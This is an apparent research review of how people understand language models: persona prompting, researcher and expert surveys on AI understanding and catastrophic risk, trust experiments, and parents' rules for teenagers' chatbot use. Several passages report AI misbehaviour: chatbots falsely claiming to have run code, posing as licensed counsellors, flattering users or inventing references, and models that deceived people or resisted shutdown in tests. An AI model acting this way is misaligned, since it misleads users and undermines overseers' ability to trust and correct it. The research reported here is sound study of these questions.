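Expert personas have consistent effects, though not always the ones people want. *Principled Personas* (2025) notes that earlier researchers often used them with the "implicit belief" that they make a model more competent. Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026), in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, tested this on six models. On a broad multiple-choice knowledge test, accuracy was 71.6 per cent without a persona, 68.0 per cent with a very short one and 66.3 per cent with a long one. In one example, a model without a persona correctly worked out that two dice total at least 3 in 35 of 36 cases. With a mathematician persona, it claimed that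 nine outcomes total less than 3, when only a double one does.

On open-ended tasks, which another language model scored out of ten, personas improved writing, role-play and the extraction of information from text. They lowered the coding score by 0.65, so starting a session with "You are a senior software engineer" may make the code worse. Hu and colleagues suggest, as a possible explanation, that a persona makes the model better at following instructions about style and format but somewhat worse at recalling facts. Several of the models were small by current standards. *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?* reached a similar conclusion from 1,140 open-ended questions and 38 expert roles.

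In that 2026 study, role prompts helped most with requests for advice, especially in medicine and psychology, while plain prompts worked better for explaining concepts in finance, law, science and technology.

Some researchers have drawn the opposite lesson and dismissed prompting. *Prompting as Scientific Inquiry* (2025) describes how prompting came to look like "dark magic" after a series of studies found that small changes in wording could greatly change a model's performance. Many researchers inferred that prompting could not be trustworthy or useful. That conclusion also goes too far. Wording clearly matters, although the popular recipes are poor guides to its effects. Meincke and colleagues found that removing the instruction about how to format the answer made performance worse, and Hu and colleagues raised refusals on one set of harmful requests from 53.2 to 70.9 per cent by giving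 models a "Safety Monitor" persona.

### Whether researchers think models understand

*What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) reports a survey of people who work on natural language processing (NLP), the study of how computers handle human language. The survey ran in May and June 2022, a few months before ChatGPT appeared. The results cover 327 of the 480 people who completed it, those who had co-authored at least two recent papers at the field's main venues. They were about 5 per cent of all the people who met that criterion.

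In the survey's best-known result, 51 per cent of researchers agreed that "some generative model trained only on text", given enough data and computing power, "could understand natural language in some non-trivial sense". The question covered possible future models, so a researcher could agree while thinking that every model that existed in 2022 understood nothing. The term "understand" was deliberately left undefined, so two people with the same view of the technology could also give opposite answers. Agreement rose to 67 per cent when the question allowed the model to learn from images and other data as well as text.

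The even split depends partly on who answered. Among researchers in the United States, 61 per cent agreed, compared with 31 per cent in Europe, and 58 per cent of men agreed, compared with 37 per cent of women. Americans made up 58 per cent of the respondents but only 35 per cent of the members of the field's professional association. If the sample had included the same share of Americans as the membership, and opinions inside and outside the United States had stayed the same, overall agreement would have been about 45 per cent.

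Michael and colleagues also asked respondents to guess what their peers thought. Respondents expected 47 per cent to agree that scaling up existing methods would be enough to solve practically any important problem in the field, but only 17 per cent did.

*Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models* (Højer, Thorn Jakobsen and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey, run between November 2024 and January 2025, that asked researchers "Do you agree that current LLM-based systems are intelligent?" Of 303 researchers, 29 per cent agreed or strongly agreed. About 40 per cent thought that future systems based on similar technology would be intelligent. Højer and colleagues recruited respondents through social media, mailing lists and their own networks, so the sample probably favours people interested in the word "intelligence", and it leans heavily towards Western universities.

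Differences between fields don't follow any obvious ranking by technical knowledge. About 86 per cent of computational linguists and 73 per cent of those who gave "AI" as their main field declined to call current systems intelligent, while about 45 per cent of cognitive scientists agreed that they were. About 56 per cent of students agreed, compared with about 23 per cent of senior researchers. People whose goal was to create intelligent technology were more likely to say that it already existed. They may be right, or they may be inclined to see success in their own line of work, and a survey can't show which.

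Respondents agreed more about what the word "intelligence" means. More than 80 per cent chose generalisation, adaptability and reasoning as criteria, and between 54 and 59 per cent said that current systems lacked each one. When they judged a list of animals and machines, more of them called ants intelligent than said the same of current language models, which ranked just above amoebas. Most of these researchers presumably knew that a language model can write a working program, so the ranking suggests that many of them were judging something other than performance on tasks.

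Only about a third of the respondents listed understanding among the things that current systems lack, and Højer and colleagues read this as a change since the even split of 2022. But respondents who left understanding unticked did not necessarily think that the systems have it. 47 per cent also left embodiment unticked, and hardly any of them can have thought that ChatGPT has a body. The two surveys also asked different people different questions. Both are now mainly of historical interest, since even the later one concerns much weaker systems than today's.

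### Tools or agents

Whether a model understands language is a separate question from whether its successors could be dangerous. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with graduate training or professional experience in machine learning. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe.) Field emailed about 1,090 people, mostly authors of papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and about 10 per cent replied. These were some of the statements they rated:

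| Statement | Agreed |
|---|---|
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% |
| Self-preservation and control drives will spontaneously emerge in sufficiently advanced AIs | 51% |
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 43% |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals or drives | 37% |
| We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly | 35% |

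People who expected future AIs to be tools also tended to think the risks were overstated and that someone could always turn off a misbehaving system. People who expected drives such as self-preservation to emerge tended to take catastrophe more seriously. Field describes these as two world views, AI as a controllable tool and AI as an uncontrollable agent. Both are folk theories mostly about systems that do not exist yet, so knowledge of current models supports either view less than it might seem to.

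The answers to the two statements are correlated, but that doesn't mean experts fall into two camps. Since 77 per cent thought researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43 per cent thought those risks were overstated, at least 20 per cent must have agreed with both. That position is reasonable, because someone can believe that a danger deserves attention and that its loudest critics exaggerate it.

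Field also found that the least concerned experts knew least about AI safety research. The survey asked about instrumental convergence, the idea that systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same subgoals, such as staying switched on. Only 21 per cent said they knew it well or fairly well, and 63 per cent had at most heard the name. Those who knew it better were less likely to say that catastrophic risks are overstated, but the correlation was weak (−0.23), with familiarity accounting for about 5 per cent of the variation in answers. The contrast was sharper for scalable oversight, the study of how people can supervise systems more capable than themselves. Of those familiar with it, 15 per cent thought we can always turn AIs off, compared with 41 per cent of the rest.

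Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the arguments. But people who already worry about AI may also be more likely to read about AI safety. In a small experiment within the survey, participants read one of four short texts, three warnings about technology and one ordinary news article, and then rated the statements again. Their views hardly moved, and the differences were not statistically significant. This doesn't support Field's explanation, but it doesn't rule it out either, because only 87 people got that far, about 22 per text, and a few minutes' reading is a weak substitute for knowing a field.

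The comparison between professions is even weaker. Safety researchers were much more worried than academics or engineers, but they made up only 9 per cent of the sample, and most of them came from the fellowship programme that funded the study. Their average scores in Field's results are all multiples of one seventh, which suggests that only seven of them answered. They also knew slightly less than the others about some standard machine learning methods. Few people in the survey had much expertise in both building these systems and how they might go wrong.

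### Why building with models may not correct a theory

Like formal knowledge, daily experience of a model's successes and failures does not seem to be enough for developers to understand how it behaves. The most direct evidence is *Prompts Are Programs Too!* (2024), which draws on interviews with 20 developers who write prompts as part of their software. Even those who had developed dozens of prompts struggled to form reliable mental models of how a model would respond. The interviews do not establish the cause of this difficulty.

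One likely cause is that a better answer after a change of wording may be due to chance. Suppose a model gets a task right 60 per cent of the time, whatever the wording. A programmer gets a bad answer, adds the promise of a tip and tries again. The tip will seem to work six times in ten, although the old prompt would have succeeded just as often. To tell whether the tip helped, the programmer would have to run both prompts many times, and few people do that once they have a working answer. Meincke and colleagues also found that a change of wording can make a large difference to one question and none on average. A developer who sees a real improvement on one question may therefore still draw the wrong general rule from it.

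Experiments have therefore established that the feedback is misleading. None of these studies followed programmers to see whether misleading feedback sustains their beliefs, so that remains a conjecture. Whether faked results sustain those beliefs is also a conjecture, because O'Brien and colleagues documented chatbots that falsely reported having run a program, but not what the users went on to believe.

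Products also change quickly. A developer who learned in early 2023 that ChatGPT couldn't run code was right at the time, but within the year it could run code for users with the right paid subscription. It is unknown how often developers miss such changes. The social media users in DeVito's research kept revising their theories as platforms changed, and programmers may do the same.

The least tested idea of all is that an explanation learned on an older model persists after the model is gone. This is plausible for habits that take little effort, such as typing "please" or "you are an expert", because nobody has much reason to check whether they still help. Norman's calculator users likewise had little reason to stop pressing CLEAR. The scepticism of senior researchers in the survey by Højer and colleagues could reflect persistence, or they may have better reasons for it. The survey was taken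 only once, so it can't show whether anyone's opinion has stayed the same. A better test would ask the same developers to predict specific results before and after a model is upgraded. Those who still predicted the old model's failures after weeks of using the new one would be relying on an outdated theory.

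## How beliefs about the machine affect trust and judgements of risk

A common worry is that someone who hears a chatbot described as a friend will come to believe it has a mind, trust its answers too much and misjudge how dangerous it is. Researchers have shown in experiments that descriptions of a model can change what people believe about it. But most of the evidence that those beliefs affect how much people rely on the model is correlational, and the main experiment on the question had mixed results. The evidence that beliefs affect how dangerous people think AI is is almost entirely correlational.

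### Descriptions change beliefs

In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026) report two experiments with short videos. In November 2024 they randomly assigned 470 US adults to watch one of three videos about language models or no video. They recruited only people who had no background in computing and rated their own knowledge of AI as basic at most, so the results may not hold for programmers.

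The three videos drew on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's argument that people can explain a complex thing by its physical workings, its purpose, or its beliefs and intentions. The machine video explained next-word prediction and why sampling produces varied replies. The tool video listed uses for language models and gave tips on writing prompts. The companion video claimed that talking to a model is "like talking to a close friend who truly cares about you". All three were less than five minutes long and had the same narrator, similar introductions and a section on how models learn from text.

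Participants then rated language models on 40 capacities, from 1 (not at all capable) to 7 (highly capable). A statistical analysis sorted the capacities into three groups. The researchers called one group "emotional", although it included having intentions and holding beliefs.

| Capacities | After the companion video | All other participants |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive, such as remembering things | 5.00 | 4.47 |
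| Emotional, such as having intentions | 2.15 | 1.62 |
| Physiological, such as getting hungry | 1.14 | 1.12 |
| Average of the three groups | 2.76 | 2.40 |

The companion video raised the cognitive and emotional ratings by about half a point each. That is a clear effect for a five-minute video, but the average emotional rating was still close to the bottom of the scale, so the video probably convinced few viewers that a chatbot cares about them. Chen and colleagues found the effect again in August 2025, when they showed the same videos to 604 new participants.

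Participants may partly have been repeating what they had just heard. The instructions told those who watched a video to base their ratings on their own experience and what they had learned from the video. Chen and colleagues checked for this by leaving out the five capacities that the companion video mentioned, and the effect remained. The picture may also have contributed to the effect, because the companion video showed the model as a robot figure, while the others showed a box labelled "LLM".

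The machine video, which explained next-word prediction, did little to reduce the mental capacities people attributed to models. *Portraying Large Language Models as Machines, Tools, or Companions*, an earlier paper by Chen, Kim and colleagues on the same 470 people, grouped the capacities differently and reported average ratings of 2.80 after the machine video, 2.90 after the tool video, 2.89 with no video and 3.37 after the companion video. There may have been little to reduce, since people who watched no video already gave low ratings for feelings and intentions.

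People who watched the companion video reported less trust in models' output than people who watched the tool video (4.31 against 4.77 out of 7), although they attributed more of a mind to the models. People who watched the machine video felt more positive about language models than people who watched nothing (4.98 against 4.48). On average, watching any of the videos made people more confident in their ratings of what models can do.

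Smaller changes in wording may have less effect on trust. In *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation*, Inie and Druga (2024) gave 954 people descriptions of fictional AI products and randomly varied whether the wording was human-like. Overall, participants were no more likely to trust the products with human-like descriptions. Trust seemed to depend more on the combination of the kind of product and the kind of human-like wording. The experiment did not measure beliefs, so the wording may have changed what people thought of the products without changing how much they trusted them.

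A system's own behaviour can also affect how people judge it. *The Siren Song of LLMs* (Shi, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) reports, from a review of earlier work, that human-like voices, empathic phrasing and calling itself "I" can make a system seem more accurate and less risky, even when the facts it gives are the same. *AI models as consciousness attributors* cites an earlier survey which found that self-reflection and emotional expression made a model seem conscious more than apparent knowledge did. The same cue made a model seem more conscious to some people and less conscious to others. An average effect near zero, like the one Inie and Druga found, could therefore hide strong reactions in opposite directions.

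*Attribution of consciousness to non-human animals* gives "I might be wrong" as an example of a phrase that makes a system seem more conscious. A developer who adds that phrase to stop people from trusting an answer too much might also encourage them to think that the system has an inner life. Technical knowledge does not reliably protect people from such cues. In 2022, a Google engineer claimed that the company's language model LaMDA was sentient, based on how it discussed emotions, morality and self-awareness. Google rejected the claim.

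### Beliefs and reliance

In their August 2025 experiment, Chen and colleagues also tested whether the videos changed how people used a model's answers. Participants answered eight two-option factual questions, such as whether it is possible to scuba dive at the sunken city of Port Royal. With each question, they saw an answer from a fictional language model called Theta. The researchers chose questions that few people could answer from memory. They made half of Theta's answers wrong and, independently, half self-contradictory. One contradictory answer stated that people can dive at Port Royal and then that the Jamaican government had banned all diving there.

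The researchers measured reliance by how often participants submitted the same answer as Theta. This happened 76.6 per cent of the time after the companion video, 75.1 after the machine video, 74.4 after the tool video and 75.8 with no video. These differences were not statistically significant, so a video that clearly changed beliefs about models' minds had no detectable effect on overall reliance.

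People who had watched the machine video agreed with 57 per cent of the contradictory answers, compared with roughly 64 per cent in the other groups. They accepted 87 per cent of the consistent answers, slightly more than the others did, so the video does not seem to have made them suspicious of every answer. This is experimental evidence that a mechanistic explanation can make people read more critically, but it comes from one sample, and Chen and colleagues have not yet repeated it.

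Being more cautious about contradictory answers did not help participants in this test, because the researchers had made those answers correct as often as consistent ones. Participants got about 45 per cent right with both kinds, slightly below the 50 per cent expected from guessing, perhaps because some of the questions had surprising answers. Outside the laboratory, a contradiction is probably a better warning sign, since at least one of the two statements must be false.

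The experiment also leaves room for a small effect of beliefs on overall reliance. In an exploratory analysis, Chen and colleagues found that people who attributed more cognitive ability to language models agreed with Theta more often, while attributing emotional capacities made no detectable difference. The odds of agreeing with Theta (the probability of agreeing divided by the probability of disagreeing) rose by a factor of about 1.18 for each extra point on the cognitive scale. Suppose that this relationship is causal and that the companion video raised cognitive ratings by half a point, as it did in the 2024 experiment. The average agreement rate in the other three groups was 75.1 per cent, so the predicted rate for the companion group would be

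odds = (0.751 / 0.249) × 1.18^0.5 ≈ 3.28

rate = 3.28 / (1 + 3.28) ≈ 76.6 per cent

The companion group's actual rate was also 76.6 per cent. Such a close match is partly luck, because the margin of error for each group was about five points. But the calculation shows that the expected effect would have been far too small for this experiment to detect.

Experience with a model can also change beliefs about it, which makes correlations between beliefs and reliance harder to interpret. Some participants rated the models' capacities before using Theta and others afterwards. Among those who had watched the companion video, the average cognitive rating was 5.83 before use and 5.41 afterwards. Among those who had watched the tool video, it was 5.33 before and 4.79 afterwards. Eight unreliable answers apparently cancelled much of the companion video's effect on beliefs about models' intelligence,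 though this analysis was also exploratory.

Other experiments have changed reliance by changing the interface. In-Mind's *How humans form beliefs about conversational AI* describes a study in which people estimated numbers with advice from ChatGPT. They gave the advice more weight when it came with an explanation or when they could ask for one, and less when the explanation suggested that the advice might be poor. They may have formed new beliefs about ChatGPT or simply judged each piece of advice by its explanation.

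### Which beliefs about minds go with trust

For *Folk psychological attributions of consciousness to large language models*, Colombatto and Fleming (2024) asked 300 US adults in July 2023 to rate ChatGPT's capacity for conscious experience from 1 (clearly none) to 100. Sixty-seven per cent gave a rating above 1, and people who used such tools more often tended to give higher ratings. Live Science reported the result under the headline *Most ChatGPT users think AI models have 'conscious experiences'*.

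The scale doesn't support that headline, because a person who chooses 3 out of 100 has only allowed for a small possibility that ChatGPT is conscious, or avoided the very end of the scale. In *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025) put the same question to 410 US adults in the summer of 2024. 57 per cent chose a number above 1, but the median rating was 6, so at least half of the sample chose 6 or lower.

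The earlier link between using chatbots more and rating ChatGPT as more conscious also did not appear in the 2024 sample, although people who used companion apps such as Replika and Character AI did give higher ratings. Companion apps may persuade people that chatbots have experiences, or people who already think so may find the apps more appealing. Either way, the earlier result is weak evidence that ordinary use of a chatbot gradually convinces people that it is conscious.

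Colombatto and colleagues also measured whether people took advice they believed came from ChatGPT. Participants chose which of two countries had the larger or smaller population, saw the advice, and could then change their answer. The advice actually came from people who had done the task before, and it was right about 62 per cent of the time, the same rate as participants on their own. When the advice conflicted with their first choice, participants switched 58 per cent of the time. Their accuracy hardly changed, so switching more often in this test showed greater trust in the advice but not better or worse judgement.

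Each participant also rated ChatGPT on 20 mental states. Ten concerned intelligence, such as knowing, planning and reasoning, and ten concerned experience, such as happiness, fear and guilt. On a scale from 1 to 100, the average was 59 for intelligence and 12 for experience. People who gave higher intelligence ratings followed the advice more. Among people who attributed almost no experience to ChatGPT, those who rated its intelligence 25 points higher switched about 8 percentage points more often. People who gave higher experience ratings switched slightly less often.

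We would expect roughly the same with a human adviser. Someone answering a question about the populations of Colombia and Germany wants an adviser who knows about populations, and the adviser's capacity for guilt doesn't matter. A capacity for feeling might matter much more in a conversation about a divorce, and Colombatto and colleagues suggest testing that. The intelligence ratings are also close to beliefs about capability. The best predictor of whether people rely on the system for facts may be their belief that it is good at facts, which they can hold with or without a theory about its mind.

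People who rated ChatGPT as more conscious reported more trust in its advice generally (a correlation of 0.25), but they were no more likely to follow its advice, and a statistical test gave strong evidence against a positive relationship. Surveys of trust in AI may therefore exaggerate how much believing in machine minds affects behaviour. The same caution applies to Cheng and colleagues' finding that metaphors for AI helped to predict trust, which also relied on self-reported trust.

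All of these relationships are correlational. A person might follow a chatbot's advice because they consider it intelligent, or consider it intelligent because they have found its advice useful. Enthusiasm for technology could also explain both. To separate these possibilities, researchers would need to change only people's beliefs about the chatbot's intelligence and then measure how much of its advice they take. They could change those beliefs by randomly assigning people to see accurate test results from either a strong model or a weak one.

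### Who people blame

Beliefs about what a chatbot is may also affect whom people hold responsible when it misleads them. Shi and colleagues interviewed 34 people, mostly young adults, about 11 scenarios in which a chatbot tried to manipulate a user. Some came close to fraud, such as one where the chatbot posed as a licensed counsellor. In others it flattered the user or recommended particular products on Amazon. For each scenario, participants compared a manipulative reply with a neutral one and discussed who was responsible.

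In earlier research on manipulative websites, users overwhelmingly blamed the company or its designers. With a chatbot, people can also blame the model. In the false counsellor scenario, 22 participants blamed the company, 8 the model and 2 the user. In a scenario where the chatbot listed academic references that some participants suspected were invented, 13 blamed the model and 11 the company. When the chatbot flattered someone excessively, 6 blamed the user, and one participant explained that users "just blindly trust" the system.

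Shi and colleagues connect these judgements to folk theories. Some participants described the chatbot as trying to persuade them, while others insisted that it was only predicting text. A third group denied that it had any inner life but still talked about its care or disappointment. Shi and colleagues suggest that these theories shape whom people blame and how easily they notice manipulation. People who believe a chatbot intends to persuade them may respond to it as they would to a person, and lower their guard. People who think it has no intentions may resist its influence but overlook subtle manipulation, because they don't think anyone is there to manipulate them.

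This is an interpretation of the interviews, and Shi and colleagues did not test it statistically. Participants' theories of the model seem to explain only part of the pattern. The same 34 people discussed every scenario, but the number who blamed the company fell from 22 in the false counsellor scenario to 11 in the invented references scenario. Most of them presumably did not change their theory between scenarios. More likely, they saw a chatbot that claims to hold a licence as something a company designed or allowed, and an invented reference as a malfunction.

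Either theory of the model can lead to more than one conclusion about blame. Someone who thinks that a chatbot only predicts text might hold the company fully responsible, because a program cannot be at fault. Someone else with the same theory might excuse the company because nobody intended the output. One participant gave a reason unrelated to the model's nature, saying that a disclaimer "puts the company in a grey area". Shi and colleagues argue that, whatever users believe about these systems, responsibility should rest with the organisations that build and deploy them.

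### Beliefs and judged danger

People who see a chatbot as human-like can find AI less threatening. *Digital Companionship* (Manoli, Pauketat and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 202 people who used either ChatGPT or Replika for more than three hours a week. Those who felt more similar to their chatbot tended to see AI in general as less of a threat. The correlation was −0.25 among ChatGPT users and −0.32 among Replika users, after adjusting for AI literacy and general attitudes to AI. ChatGPT users who thought the chatbot had a sense of right and wrong also tended to see AI as less of a threat.

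Manoli and colleagues suggest that views of one chatbot may carry over to AI as a whole. The reverse is also possible, since people already at ease with AI may connect with a chatbot more easily. The correlations are modest, and heavy users are not typical of the public. Still, the findings contrast with Field's survey of experts, in which those who expected future AI systems to develop drives such as self-preservation took catastrophic risk more seriously. People who attribute a mind to AI can imagine it as either a friend or an adversary. Their fear seems to depend on what they think the system wants and whether they think anyone could stop it.

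The most detailed figures on the public's beliefs about capability and danger come from a poll commissioned in autumn 2025 by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI. The institute organised a 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, and in October 2025 it published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. The report by the research firm Bryson Gillette, *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), covers 2,000 US adults, with a margin of error of 2.2 percentage points for the full sample.

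Respondents judged whether AI could already do various things, and the pollsters scored their answers out of 16. They classed 24 per cent of respondents as high scorers (12 or more correct), 61 per cent as moderate (8 to 11) and 15 per cent as low (7 or fewer). They also asked about possible future systems, including "superhuman" AI that greatly exceeds the best human performance at almost every cognitive task.

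| View | High scorers | Moderate | Low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible human extinction is a good reason not to build superhuman AI | 79% | 65% | 48% |
| AI becoming impossible to control is a good reason not to build it | 77% | 66% | 52% |
| Creating abundance is a good reason to build it | 71% | 67% | 54% |
| Ending disease, ageing and death is a good reason to build it | 55% | 60% | 55% |

The link between knowing more about AI and fearing it more comes partly from how the pollsters scored knowledge. They counted it as correct to say that AI can already deceive humans and that it can already act to prevent people from shutting it down. Fewer than half of respondents gave the correct answer about deception, and even fewer did so about shutdown. Both answers are defensible, because researchers have observed such behaviour in tests, but they are also two of the main reasons people give for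 fearing advanced AI.

Two people who each answer 10 of the other 14 questions correctly can end up in different knowledge groups. One who also believes that AI can deceive people and resist shutdown scores 12 and counts as a high scorer, while one who believes neither scores 10 and counts as moderate. The scoring therefore puts the person with more reason to worry in the more knowledgeable group. Those two answers can also lift someone from 6 to 8 and out of the low group.

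The score is also a problem for studying folk theories because it counted as correct the view that AI cannot experience genuine emotions. That may be true of current systems, but philosophers still disagree about it, and someone who thinks a chatbot might have feelings lost a point.

Low scorers also found fewer reasons of any kind persuasive, perhaps because they were more often unsure or paid less attention. The poll's questions about benefits allow a rough correction for this. Across the six listed risks of superhuman AI, high scorers were on average 25 percentage points more likely than low scorers to see a good reason not to build it. Across the six benefits, they were 8 points more likely to see a good reason to build it. A general tendency to agree could therefore explain about a third of the gap on risks. For "expert-level" AI, which would match skilled professionals, the gaps were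 18 points for risks and 11 for benefits, so the same tendency could explain more than half of the gap on risks.

Neither the scoring nor this tendency necessarily explains the whole relationship. The pollsters could check by rescoring people without the questions about deception and shutdown. If people who score higher on the remaining questions, such as those about translation and film recommendations, are still more worried about extinction, that would be much better evidence that general knowledge of AI goes with concern. If the gap mostly disappears, the poll would still support the narrower conclusion that people who think AI can already deceive and resist shutdown are more worried about what later systems might do.

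Even that would show only a correlation. High scorers were older and more likely to have a college degree, and they thought more often about the long-term effects of AI. People who are already worried may read more about AI, and so learn about the tests in which models deceived people or resisted shutdown. The same problem affects Field's finding that experts who knew less about AI safety were less concerned.

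The wording also makes it hard to tell how dangerous people think AI is. Someone could consider extinction extremely unlikely and still think the risk is a good reason not to build something, because the loss would be so great. Before answering, respondents read that critics warn of "extreme risks", that supporters expect "enormous benefits", and that many AI researchers think superhuman AI could follow expert-level AI within months or even weeks. Since everyone read this, it can't easily explain differences between high and low scorers, but it may have raised concern overall. Chen and colleagues' videos show that a few minutes of description can change what people believe about these systems.

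In the same poll, 52 per cent of people who worked in AI or machine learning supported unrestricted development of advanced AI, more than in any other group the pollsters singled out. Support was 46 per cent among people who described their knowledge of AI as advanced or expert, and 39 per cent among low scorers. This seems to contradict the idea that knowledge leads to worry. People who work in AI may have good technical reasons to think the dangers are exaggerated, but their careers also depend on the technology.

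The finding that 52 per cent of AI workers supported development without restrictions is weaker evidence than it looks. The option they supported most was slow, heavily regulated development, so at least 52 per cent must have supported that too. At least 4 per cent therefore supported both, and the real overlap was probably larger. Some may have wanted different rules for different systems, and others may have agreed with whatever they read. AI workers are also a small part of the population, so the poll may have included few of them. If it included 60, for example, the margin of error on their answers would be about 13 percentage points.

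Most importantly, people can support unrestricted development without thinking that AI is safe. Sixty per cent of all respondents considered competition with other countries a good reason to develop expert-level AI. An engineer who takes the risk of extinction seriously might still oppose restrictions at home because they think a less careful rival would ignore them and develop expert-level AI first.

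## What parents believe about chatbots and the rules they set

In interviews, many parents describe a chatbot as a kind of search engine or study aid. In surveys, most parents would let a teenager use one for those purposes, but few would allow it for emotional support. Researchers still largely don't know whether parents' beliefs about chatbots predict what they allow, because studies have mostly covered beliefs in small sets of interviews and permission in large surveys, with different parents in each.

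### What parents take a chatbot to be

The most direct evidence is *Exploring Parent-Child Perceptions on Safety in Generative AI* (Yu, Sharma and colleagues, 2024), which reports interviews with 13 US parents and 7 teenagers between January and May 2024. All the parents had used generative AI and had a child aged 13 to 17. The interviewers asked how such tools work and encouraged parents to draw where their data goes. Most parents (eight or nine of the 13, by the paper's definition of "most") pictured a search engine. Some also believed the system verifies its answers, and one mother assumed it used "some form of fact-based checking".

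The belief that chatbots fact-check their answers is riskier than the belief that they search the web, which many now do. A parent who thinks the chatbot has already checked an answer has less reason to teach a child to check it.

Other parents think of AI as a tutor. In *SET-PAiREd* (2025), a study of an educational robot for young children, one parent valued AI because it "can access a huge amount of information very fast". Two of the parents who praised this efficiency also worried that children would depend on AI instead of developing their own abilities. Parents can therefore hold the same belief about what AI can do and use it to justify either allowing AI or limiting it.

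There is less evidence about parents who see a chatbot as a toy or a companion. *What Parents Can See* (Berkane, Bischops and colleagues, 2026) analysed Reddit posts about young people's use of AI companions, which are chatbots used for social, emotional or romantic conversation. One parent described an app as a fun version of ChatGPT in which children could talk to characters like Batman. Other parents could not tell whether their child was talking to software or real people.

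Researchers often ask parents what worries them about AI without asking how they think it works. For example, the questionnaire in *Understanding Parents' Complex Views of AI for Children's Pretend Play* (2026) includes items on bias, wrong answers and data collection, as well as on concern that AI systems may not show how they generated a response. A parent can have that last concern without any theory of how the system generated the response.

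A parent can hold more than one of these ideas, for instance by picturing a tutor that works by searching. Still, each idea suggests different rules. A parent who reasoned strictly from one of them might decide as follows:

| Decision | Search tool | Tutor | Companion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access and age | Allow it at the same age as web search | Allow it when schoolwork calls for it | Wait until the child is older, or refuse |
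| Supervision | Check the history for unsuitable topics | Look at the finished work | Notice long hours and changes in mood, and talk about them |
| Homework | Allow looking things up | Allow explanations but not finished answers | Make no special rule |
| Emotional use | Make no rule, because it seems unlikely | Send the child to a person instead | Decide whether to forbid, limit or discuss it |
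| Personal data | Keep names and addresses out of questions | Share the child's level but not school records | Treat the chat as a diary that a company may read |

### Access and age

The age at which parents first allow chatbots is poorly documented, but forum posts describe the kinds of limits parents set. Berkane and colleagues collected 139 posts from parenting forums and 1,489 from teenagers' forums, all written between January 2023 and July 2026. They had a language model classify the posts and compared a sample of its answers with their own. In 39 per cent of the parents' posts, the parent restricted access, for instance by deleting an app or allowing a ten-year-old fifteen minutes of ChatGPT a day.

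Parents typically set restrictions after discovering something alarming, such as sexual messages on a child's phone, so the restrictions look more like reactions to one event than rules derived from a theory. The percentages can't serve as estimates for parents in general, because people often post on these forums when something has gone wrong.

In the interviews by Yu and colleagues, the mother who believed in fact-checking had some of the strictest controls, giving her children a phone that scans their messages and apps for danger. These controls would be hard to predict from her theory of chatbots. She introduced them after her children had looked up sexual material online.

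### Supervision

In 37 per cent of the posts, parents described supervising their child's chatbot use without taking part, usually by reading chat logs. In another 32 per cent, they mentioned talking to the child about rules or risks. Parents described using the chatbot with their child in only 3 per cent of posts, and those children were young.

Reading the log works well if a child uses the chatbot like a search engine, since an unsuitable question or answer will stand out. It works less well if the chatbot is a companion. Berkane and colleagues point out that a conversation about a fight with a friend looks like any other conversation, even if the child now has such conversations only with the chatbot. They also cite 2026 research by Yu and others in which parents treated single events, such as a mention of flirtation, as high risk, while child development experts looked for patterns over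 time.

Parents also face practical obstacles. Yu and colleagues found that the controls built into phones could limit screen time and downloads but could not filter what a chatbot wrote. Nobody can rate a chatbot's reply in advance, as they can a film, because the reply does not exist until the child asks for it. Some parents therefore read the chat history or had the child use the parent's account, but a child can delete or alter the history.

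Estimates of how many parents talk to their children about chatbots depend on the survey question. In a Pew Research Center survey, 54 per cent of parents of teenagers said they had ever talked with their teenager about using chatbots. Berkane and colleagues cite a 2026 preprint by Liu, Wang and Yip that found only about a fifth of parents had discussed appropriate AI use with their child in the previous six months. Both findings can be true, since a parent who once asked a teenager how to use ChatGPT could answer yes to Pew's question.

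### Homework and emotional use

The Pew survey provides the best figures on permission. For *What parents say about their teen's AI use*, McClain, Anderson and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,458 US teenagers aged 13 to 17 and their parents in September and October 2025, with a margin of error of 3.3 percentage points. They asked parents whether they would be okay with eight uses of chatbots, and asked teenagers whether they had ever used chatbots in those ways. These are the shares of all parents and all teenagers, from the full results that Pew Research Center (2026) published:

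| Use | Parents okay with it | Teenagers who had done it |
|---|---|---|
| Searching for information | 79% | 57% |
| Fun or entertainment | 69% | 47% |
| Creating or editing images or videos | 66% | 38% |
| Summarising an article, book or video | 64% | 42% |
| Help with schoolwork | 58% | 54% |
| Getting news | 50% | 19% |
| Casual conversation | 28% | 16% |
| Emotional support or advice | 18% | 12% |

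None of the published questions asked parents how a chatbot works. Parents seem to accept chatbots as search tools, mostly accept them as tutors and reject them as companions, but their answers fit these theories only loosely. At least 29 per cent accepted their child using a chatbot to search for information but not to get news, although a search engine provides both. These parents may doubt that chatbots report news accurately, or they may want to keep their child away from some news whatever its source.

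The schoolwork question also combines uses that parents who think of a chatbot as a tutor would distinguish. Among the teenagers who had used chatbots for schoolwork, 89 per cent had researched a topic, 79 per cent had solved a maths problem and 64 per cent had edited their own writing. Parents may have said yes or no depending on whether they imagined an explanation of fractions or a finished essay. Nearly all the parents Yu and colleagues interviewed worried that their children would copy answers and avoid thinking, which parents could worry about whether they think of a chatbot as a search engine or a tutor.

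In the Pew survey, 58 per cent of parents were not comfortable with their children using chatbots for emotional support, and 20 per cent were unsure. Parents with opposite beliefs about machine minds could give the same answer. They might object because a chatbot feels nothing and its comfort is therefore empty, or because it seems so human that a child could become attached to it. Three in ten parents in lower-income households were comfortable with this use, a larger share than among better-off parents. Pew did not ask why, but one possible reason is the cost of counselling, which is unrelated to how chatbots work.

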